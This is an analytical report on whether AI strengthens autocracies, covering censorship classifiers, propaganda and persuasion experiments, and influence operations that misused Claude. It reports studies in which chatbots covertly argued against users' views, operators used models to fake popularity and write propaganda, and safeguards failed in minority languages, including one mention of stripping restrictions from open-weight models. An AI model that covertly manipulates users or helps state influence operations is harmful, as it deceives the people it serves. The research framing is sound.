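Censorship may also make the censors' software worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Fear makes people reveal less, and censors delete much of what bolder people write, so the remaining posts used to train a classifier contain few examples of serious dissent. This matters little in quiet times, when few people express serious dissent, but in a crisis thousands of people may suddenly write things that hardly appeared in the training data.

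Yang tested how repression affects the accuracy of automated censorship, using ten million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more posts from the same censored source barely helped.

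He then tried adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users could discuss the same subjects without Chinese censorship. Farrell writes that this improved accuracy significantly. Law is more pessimistic and cites academic simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both can be right if the foreign posts correct only part of the bias. People inside China use puns and allusions that may be unfamiliar to users abroad and to foreign workers hired to label posts. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they do not give the censors new examples of coded language.

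Yang and Roberts develop an implication of this result in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023). Autocracies can collect useful data from democracies, so their censorship may work better because other countries do not censor. Democracies that train models on the world's text also take in text that repression has distorted.

Law concludes that AI has not removed the need for human censors. Exported Chinese censorship equipment also relies on analysts, who review its alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of keeping order. In the interview with Truex, Pan adds that language models make text easier to sort but also easier to produce, so censors may have far more of it to read.

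### Do models trained on the world's text solve the problem?

Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, when a company's classifier learned mostly from posts its own staff had labelled. A modern language model is trained on a large share of the public internet, including uncensored Chinese writing from Taiwan and the diaspora and foreign reporting on nearly everything that China suppresses. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, and the foreign models were seldom completely wrong. A model with that knowledge can recognise an allusion to Tiananmen even if Weibo users haven't discussed it.

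This weakens the argument considerably. The censor no longer has to collect thousands of examples of dissent, because the model has already been trained on dissent from countries where people express it openly. A language model can often recognise a new complaint from its resemblance to old ones, despite Law's claim that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". If people invent a slogan that the model misses, an official can add a line to its instructions as soon as he hears of it. Yang's claim that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem now looks too strong as applied to censorship, though nobody seems to have repeated his experiment with a current model.

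New forms of protest still give people some time before censors respond. When demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, there were no words to detect, and the same image could have come from a stationery advertisement. The authorities can ban pictures of blank paper once they understand what it means, but by then many people may have seen them. The delay might be hours instead of days, but even a few hours could be enough to gather a crowd for a protest that evening.

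Chinese companies face another difficulty if they use their own public models for censorship. Roberts says DeepSeek would not answer some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A model that avoids politics is bad at classifying political posts. But a company could run a less restricted model internally, or remove the restrictions from an open-weight one, so this is a minor obstacle.

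The text that models learn from also contains a good deal of state propaganda. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which five Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time. The researchers also took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on little or no such material and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. Its answers became more favourable to Beijing. Such training can help a censor, because a model that has learned the official line well can more easily detect departures from it.

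Foreign text does not solve the ruler's problem of preference falsification, where people hide their real views, because it cannot reveal what a worker in Henan has decided not to write.

### Minority languages

Automated censorship is weaker in languages that have little text online. China officially recognises 55 ethnic minorities, whose members speak hundreds of languages and dialects, and the Ethnic Unity Law has made monitoring them more urgent. According to Radio Free Asia's *Explained* (2026), the 65-article law requires Tibetans, Uyghurs, Mongolians and others to build a shared national identity. Lopez and Ottinger add that it forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and that Article 52 requires local governments to detect ethnic tensions early. They argue that only AI could do the work of enforcing the law on this scale.

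Some researchers expect officials to use AI to find forbidden content, including in minority languages, and to produce approved material. They think the policing of content is weaker than most people assume. Models they tested wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, so the safeguards that work in larger languages had failed. But this is only indirect evidence about censorship, because a model that can write hate speech in Kazakh evidently knows some Kazakh, and it might recognise the same words in someone else's post if an official asked it to.

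The state is trying to close the gap. According to a summary by Korea JoongAng Daily (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's report describes text, video and audio systems in development for Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian. Lopez and Ottinger find that the state has made progress in collecting the data needed, but that this has not yet improved commercial models. Companies have little commercial reason to improve a model's Tibetan, so the platforms may be worse than the security services at reading what minorities write. A platform could also refuse to carry posts in a language it cannot read.

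China's new ethnic unity law may eventually make censorship easier to automate. If Tibetan and Uyghur children grow up writing mainly in Mandarin, they will be using the language that the censors' software processes best. Article 15 gives Mandarin priority in education and government, and schools must now use it as the basic language of teaching. Tibetan and Uyghur representatives told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that the law aimed to erase their communities, according to The Straits Times' *China's new ethnic unity law legalising cultural 'erasure', minorities warn at UN* (2026).

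## Does propaganda made with AI work?

A government that deletes its critics' posts usually also publishes its own version of events, and language models can now write that version in almost any quantity for very little money. Whether this helps a ruler depends on the goal, because propaganda can be useful even if it changes nobody's mind.

### Persuasion, distraction and shows of strength

A lot of Chinese propaganda aims to distract people rather than persuade them that the government is right. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts* (2017), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, analysed leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Most praised the country, the Party or its heroes, and hardly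 any argued with critics. They came in bursts when people might have organised a protest, and King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the posts were meant to change the subject. The researchers also estimated that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year.

GPT-5.6 Luna could write all 448 million posts for about $16,000 at its batch price, if each post ran to 60 tokens. Present-day models are well suited to distraction, because a distracting post only has to look normal. But using a model may save little money, because the people who wrote the Zhanggong posts mostly had other government jobs and apparently got no extra pay for writing them. King and his co-authors used the content and timing of the posts to infer that their aim was distraction, and did not measure whether readers were distracted.

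Propaganda can also discourage opposition by showing people how strong the government is. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university for *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it better able to keep order and were less willing to join in dissent. On Huang's account, propaganda can work this way even on people who don't believe it, because they still notice that the government has the resources to produce so much of it and make everyone sit through it.

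AI may weaken this effect, because a flood of posts doesn't demonstrate a government's strength once any marketing agency can produce one. Compulsory classes and identical front pages still demonstrate it, because they require control of schools and newspapers.

### What a nine-minute conversation can do

Most recent research is about persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. On average, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions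 would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so these results probably overstate what a government could achieve with posts and articles.

Elections are a harder test because many voters have already made up their minds. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises similar experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before three national elections. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by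 about ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. By comparison, it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, cautioned in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that voting intentions are not votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) later measured behaviour directly. Models tried to get people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

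The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. A ruler with a loyal minority might therefore use chatbots to bring his supporters to a rally without converting anyone. But signing a petition takes less effort than attending a rally, and the opposition could use the same method. The experiment also did not test whether chatbots can persuade critics to stay at home, which is mostly what an autocrat wants.

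### Facts mattered more than tailoring

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten.

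The share of claims that fact-checking software rated as accurate also fell, from 78% to 62%. But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A propagandist who wants as many supporting claims as possible may run out of true ones.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages, and *Testing theories of political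 persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched to people's personalities worked better than other ads.

These results are some evidence against part of Amodei's fear that AI agents will use what they know about someone to shape his opinions. They do not refute it, because an agent would learn much more over several months than a short profile contains. For now, a security service's files on individuals look more useful for policing them than for persuading them.

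Governments do not need a leading model to produce persuasive propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which was at least as large as the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so a government copying the method would need a lot of data on what persuades its own citizens.

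*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested persuasion on 5,267 people, covering immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found that the chatbot was not consistently more persuasive than humans. The main advantage of AI is that it can hold a million conversations at once, if that many people are willing to talk to it.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

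In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout. At the end, some people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly about basic income.

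| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero. The main difficulty was finding occasions to bring up basic income, which the chatbot mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added suggested topics and economic news after the first five weeks to encourage such conversations. Those who did encounter it hardly changed their minds, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

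Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter a company from trying harder to persuade users, since they could leave. The deterrent is weaker in a country that blocks foreign chatbots and makes every domestic one follow the same line.

The open conversation had a large effect even though people could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A government might therefore do better by making people talk to an openly partisan chatbot, for example as homework or workplace training. Nobody seems to have tested this, and people who resent the assignment may pay it as little attention as they can.

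### People who distrust the state

Results from volunteers in democracies may not apply to people who have lived with state propaganda all their lives. Some evidence suggests that distrust of the source matters less than one might expect. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told participants that the same chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company, then had it discuss a subject such as government surveillance with them. The chatbot's persuasive power did not depend on where people thought it came from. But a citizen judging a government that has jailed his neighbour is in a different position from someone judging a foreign company.

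Other studies suggest that people resist persuasion when they suspect an agenda. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain viewed political outreach less favourably when AI carried it out. Velez and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. Citizens of an autocracy have good reason to suspect such bias in any chatbot their government approves.

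Propaganda is also likely to be more persuasive on subjects people can't check against their own experience, such as a foreign war or a distant minority, than on the everyday grievances that can set off protests. A worker who has not been paid for three months can check a chatbot's claims about the economy against his own bank account. An experiment inside an autocracy would be hard to interpret, because participants who feared the government might falsely say they had been persuaded.

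### Operations that governments and companies have run

Propagandists outside the laboratory have to find their own audience, and most of those that Anthropic caught using Claude had little success. The report that covers the surveillance cases also describes nine influence operations. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020 as a way to compare operations by how far their content spreads. It has six categories:

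1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It moves beyond social media into the mainstream media.
5. Celebrities or politicians amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

| Operation | Who ran it | Category | Known reach |
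|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian media coordinator linked to the Wagner Group's influence branch | Four | Daily broadcasts on one FM station, Telegram and local news outlets |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state propaganda institutions | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator, linked to UAE officials (high confidence) | Three | Several platforms, no confirmed effect on policy |
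| Fake news in rural Bangladesh | One supporter of the ousted Awami League | Three | Videos on three platforms, no evidence of a wider audience |
| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | Two | No evidence that it reached real communities |
| About 70 fake news sites | An advertising agency in France | Two | At least 8,913 articles, little engagement |
| Iranian exile campaign | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Two | The group's own media and accounts |
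| Kenyan political posts | One local operator | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Russian state-media desks | Four people supplying Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to a television broadcast |

The Malaysian platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its operators used Claude to build tools that targeted voters by race, religion and attitudes to royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Fake views can make a politician look popular without persuading anyone directly, so they are closer to Huang's show of strength than to an argument. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

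The Iranian institutions used Claude mostly for planning, including manuals, invented personas and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. One ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh ("catapult"), in which dozens of activists rewrote material from the security services to make it seem to come from independent voices. It paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Another attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings, during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. The campaigns' Category Three rating is based partly on sympathetic channels, so it does not show that the campaigns reached anyone who disagreed with the government.

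The UAE-directed campaign paid for about 300 fake influencer accounts, but its more original work was aimed at a small audience. The operator copied the identity of a Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports, and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council that avoided mentioning the UAE. He also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and several journalists. Anthropic's overview says testimony was delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company could not confirm whether any reached its intended audience.

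A campaign like this can succeed by influencing a few diplomats, whatever the public sees. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly says that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for other kinds. The scale also measures only how far content spreads, while SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened anyway. None of the ratings in the table measures such a change.

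The Russian desks could reach an audience most easily because established news outlets carried their work. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A network of outlets then repeated the articles so that they seemed independently confirmed. The same person spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Sandu's party kept its majority, but the number of votes the claims changed can't be determined from that result. An employee of another state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts for live television, some of which went on air.

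The operation with the highest rating, Category Four, also had its own outlet, a Central African radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up in 2017. The rating therefore reflects an existing broadcaster more than skill at persuasion. Claude wrote scripts and posts for the operation, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used Claude to score staff articles and recommend which employees to dismiss.

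Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. The low ratings elsewhere are weaker evidence of failure because the company shut down some operations before they could build an audience. But OpenAI has reported similar failures. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a foreign campaign that tried to exploit American worries about data centres. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

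### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, give a view of Chinese propaganda work that does not depend on American AI companies. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicized the 399 pages in August 2025. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the documents promote a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System" as a way for China to win arguments against the West. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that GoLaxy apparently used AI-driven campaigns to shape opinion and suppress dissent in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

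GoLaxy appears to have close ties to the Chinese state. Defense One (2025) writes that a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and that the documents suggest it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. But there was no public confirmation that the government controlled it directly. The company denies any affiliation with a government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

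The documents are better evidence of ambition than of success. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* records that in 2020 GoLaxy reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. That was two years before ChatGPT was released, so at least some of the company's work did not need a modern chatbot. The tracking also doesn't show that GoLaxy changed the account owners' minds. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) mentions a claim by X's head of product that China controls five to ten million accounts on the platform, but even that many fake accounts may have a small real audience.

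### State media inside chatbots

Governments can also reach people through chatbots they do not control, because the models are trained on text from state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

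The researchers' experiment with Llama 2, which Fortune reported, had shown that training on such text can make a model more favourable to Beijing. They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, all translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. When the questions had nothing to do with China, they chose that answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced a similar pattern in four commercial models.

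A wider comparison covered 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable AI models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. A small autocracy could therefore benefit even if it has never built a chatbot. In some languages, state media makes up a large share of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles, found that they made up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

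The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to propaganda. The Llama experiment addresses this in part, because scripted news changed the model more than ordinary Chinese web text did. But Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Their main measure records which of two answers is more favourable, not by how much, so the 75% figure could reflect many small differences. None of these experiments tested whether the answers changed what users believed.

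Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian state propaganda for a model for European languages. The developers also filtered by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects and leaves mostly the official one online. Blocking known state websites would not be enough, because only 12% of the matching Chinese documents in the CulturaX study came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere.

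For now, this influence seems to be a by-product of propaganda that governments wrote for people. Waight and her co-authors worry that governments will begin to write for the models too. A reader who distrusts *People's Daily* may accept the same claim from an American chatbot, because the reader can't tell from the answer where the claim came from.

### When the state also controls the alternatives

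AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence that this has made it more effective. A model may be very persuasive in a conversation, but most people do not seek out political arguments with a chatbot, and most fake accounts attract few real readers. Writing was probably never the main obstacle for propagandists, since the Russian operators who reached the most people already had a radio station or a news agency.

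A government that also controls the rival sources is in a stronger position. Suppose that half of 100 posts about a factory protest criticise the authorities, and officials want to reduce that share to 5%. Without censorship, they would have to add 900 posts of their own. If they can delete 45 of the 50 critical posts, they need to add only 45. They can also order platforms at home to cooperate, so they don't have to hide their fake accounts from them as they do abroad.

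A state's control over competing sources also changes how the persuasion experiments apply. Vargiu and Nai doubt that the effects would be as large in real politics, where many messages compete for attention and people can ignore the ones they dislike. In an autocracy, there may be few competing messages and perhaps nobody free to correct the false claims that an information-heavy chatbot makes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could detect a chatbot that had started pushing a political line. Researchers abroad could still test a state's chatbot, but censors could keep their findings from its users.

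People who know that the state lets them hear only one side may stop believing any of it. That would make propaganda less persuasive, but it would do much less to keep it from distracting people or convincing them that resistance is futile. A reader who believes none of the government's cheerful posts may still miss a post about a protest among them, and a student bored by political education can still conclude that the government is too strong to challenge.

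## Has AI made autocracies harder to unseat?

To show that AI has kept a ruler in office, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to such an estimate. It covers facial recognition in China between 2013 and 2020, before the police had useful language models, so its evidence concerns an earlier generation of AI.

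### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The four economists combined two sets of records. The first came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. It included 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, such as protests, public demands and threats of boycotts. The second was a finance ministry database of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched the contracts against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 between those companies and police or other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a company agreed to supply a city police department in Heilongjiang with a system covering at least 30 million people.

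Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When a prefecture (a city and the area around it) had about 18 more incidents of unrest, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts for the technology in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Those differences equal one standard deviation in unrest and about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

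But something else might have caused both. A building boom, for example, could bring wage disputes and also fill the local treasury. To address this, the researchers used the weather as a source of chance variation in unrest. Heavy rain can keep people indoors, and extreme weather can cause hardship that leads them to protest, but the police don't control the weather. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then looked only at the unrest that these combinations predicted.

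This method gave a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method splits the data at random, and these figures come from a single split. The median across 100 splits was 0.24, so the simpler estimate of 0.2 may be closer to the truth.

Because unrest leads police to buy AI, places with a lot of AI tend to be places that have had a lot of trouble. Comparing them with quieter places could make AI look useless even if it worked. The researchers concede, in words that MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes, that they "cannot directly estimate the effect". Instead, they tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

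Unrest = a × AI stock + b × favourable weather + c × (favourable weather × AI stock) + other factors

"Favourable" weather means weather favourable to unrest, and the AI stock is all the AI the agencies had bought up to the previous quarter. If c is negative, favourable weather produces less unrest where the AI stock is larger. The table shows how many standard deviations unrest rose when the weather was one standard deviation more favourable.

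| What local authorities had bought | With an average stock | With a stock one standard deviation larger |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for the police | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police AI combined with high-resolution cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| AI for banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 (no statistically significant difference) |

More police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, presumably because someone still had to watch the footage. The third row is a check on whether well-run, modern local governments had less unrest anyway. If they did, AI in hospitals should also have predicted less unrest, but it did not.

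Beraja and colleagues also found that past unrest, police recruitment and local leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain the result. But only the weather varied by chance, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. The statistical evidence is also moderate. The main estimate just misses the 5% significance threshold in the simplest model, but meets it when the model includes all the controls.

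News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. The researchers argue that Chinese censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest, and they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. But a prefecture that invests heavily in policing might also be better at keeping its protests out of the news.

The study provides some of the best evidence that AI can replace security staff. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These findings cover only recruitment, so they do not show that police forces shrank overall.

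"AI-tocracy" describes a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the contracts help companies develop more of it, and the new products help police control later unrest. Companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture that had recently had high unrest. But Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet. Their evidence is about local incidents, most of which did not threaten the Communist Party.

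### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government keeps order. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes between radicals, who will organise protests, and moderates, who join only if they are discontented enough. A large protest needs both. A government that cannot tell them apart has to keep the moderates content by paying for services that everyone uses, such as hospitals. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the government can save money by jailing them and spending less on everyone else.

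Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group then increased public security spending by 3.6% to 11.6% more than the others, depending on the statistical method, and increased welfare spending by less.

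In the second phase, 660 counties tried out networks of street cameras, which came into operation between 2008 and 2012. Each county had about 0.1 more political prisoners per year than would otherwise be expected, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13. The counties also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, and their grain production, which Xu used as a sign of public investment in farming, was 4.7% lower. The number of pupils in school did not change.

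Officials spread the camera counties fairly evenly across the provinces, and earlier arrests did not predict which counties they chose. That makes it less likely that they simply picked the most rebellious places. By 2017, however, the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which.

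Most of the Golden Shield equipment that Xu studied was not AI, but the study suggests that better information could help a ruler keep the same degree of order for less money, without changing how often people protest. The saving might not last, because people who get fewer hospital beds have more to complain about, and some moderates may eventually become radicals.

Surveillance might also provoke dissent more directly. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a mathematical model in which surveillance frightens citizens because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But when citizens have access to public information, surveillance can also give them a chance to coordinate, which can increase dissent.

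### Comparing regimes around the world

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, looked beyond China. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and promoted platforms under its own control. They then compared the index with protests and regime collapses from 2001 to 2017. Much of what the index covers does not involve AI.

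| Outcome in a given year | Usual rate | Change when digital repression was one unit higher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one anti-government protest | 58% | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
| Collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | 1.3 percentage points lower |
| Collapse, comparing the same regime over time | 3.7% | Close to zero, not statistically significant |

One unit is slightly more than a standard deviation. A fall in the yearly risk of collapse from 3.7% to 2.4% would be substantial. If the risk stayed constant at the lower level, a regime's median life would be about 29 years instead of 18. But the difference appears only when regimes are compared with each other, and even then two other statistical methods gave no significant result. When a particular government increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed. One explanation is that governments that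 were already secure also tended to be good at controlling the internet.

The effect on protest is more convincing because Frantz and colleagues found it by following the same regimes over time. They cite Cambodia, where thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government attacked the protesters, blocked Facebook for a time, created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and gave itself more power over telecommunications companies. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though the violence may have contributed to this drop as much as the monitoring.

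Governments also seem to combine digital repression with violence. Frantz and colleagues found that governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing. In Egypt, for example, the authorities reportedly installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what they learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. If this pattern holds for AI, cheaper surveillance will not make repression less violent.

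Of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, ten fell to protests. Beraja and colleagues found that AI reduced weather-driven unrest in China by a quarter. If AI also prevented a quarter of the falls to protests, the yearly risk of collapse would drop from 3.7% to 3.5%, and the median regime would last about a year longer. Another 19 regimes fell through elections, many of them during mass protests. If AI prevented a quarter of those falls as well, the risk would drop to 3.1%, and the median regime would last 22 years instead of 18.

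This assumes that police technology affects a national uprising the same way it affects a local dispute, which is doubtful. The effect on an uprising could be larger, because stopping many small protests may prevent a big one from forming, or smaller, because police who can identify a few hundred people may be helpless against a million.

### Uprisings in China and Iran

China had the world's most extensive system of digital surveillance when protests against its pandemic controls spread in 2022. Opposition had been growing for months despite heavy online censorship, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). In October, someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked surveillance and called for an end to dictatorship. In November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where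 many residents had spent months under lockdown. Crowds gathered in several cities. Some people held up the blank sheets of paper that gave the White Paper protests their name, and some openly criticised the central leadership.

Cameras and automated filters did not stop the crowds from forming. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the authorities had designed the system to identify individuals and that it struggled when so many people shared the same grievance. Nobody can tell whether the arrests or the end of most pandemic controls did more to stop the protests. The Party stayed in power without using mass violence, but it had to make a large concession.

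Iran's rulers relied much more on force. In September 2022, a young woman named Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. After the protests that followed, the authorities installed AI cameras in the streets to detect women with uncovered hair. Many women continued to go without a headscarf even though the cameras could identify them, because the threat of punishment was not frightening enough to stop such a widespread practice.

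In January 2026, millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. AI had not prevented the uprising, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived it through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Surveillance may still have helped the security forces decide whom to arrest, since Iran's agencies were building files on their opponents at the time. The uprising is mainly evidence against the idea that present-day AI can keep people off the streets. It is also consistent with Amodei's argument that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, because the regime would probably have been in much greater danger if its forces had refused to shoot.

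### Governments that fell in Bangladesh and Syria

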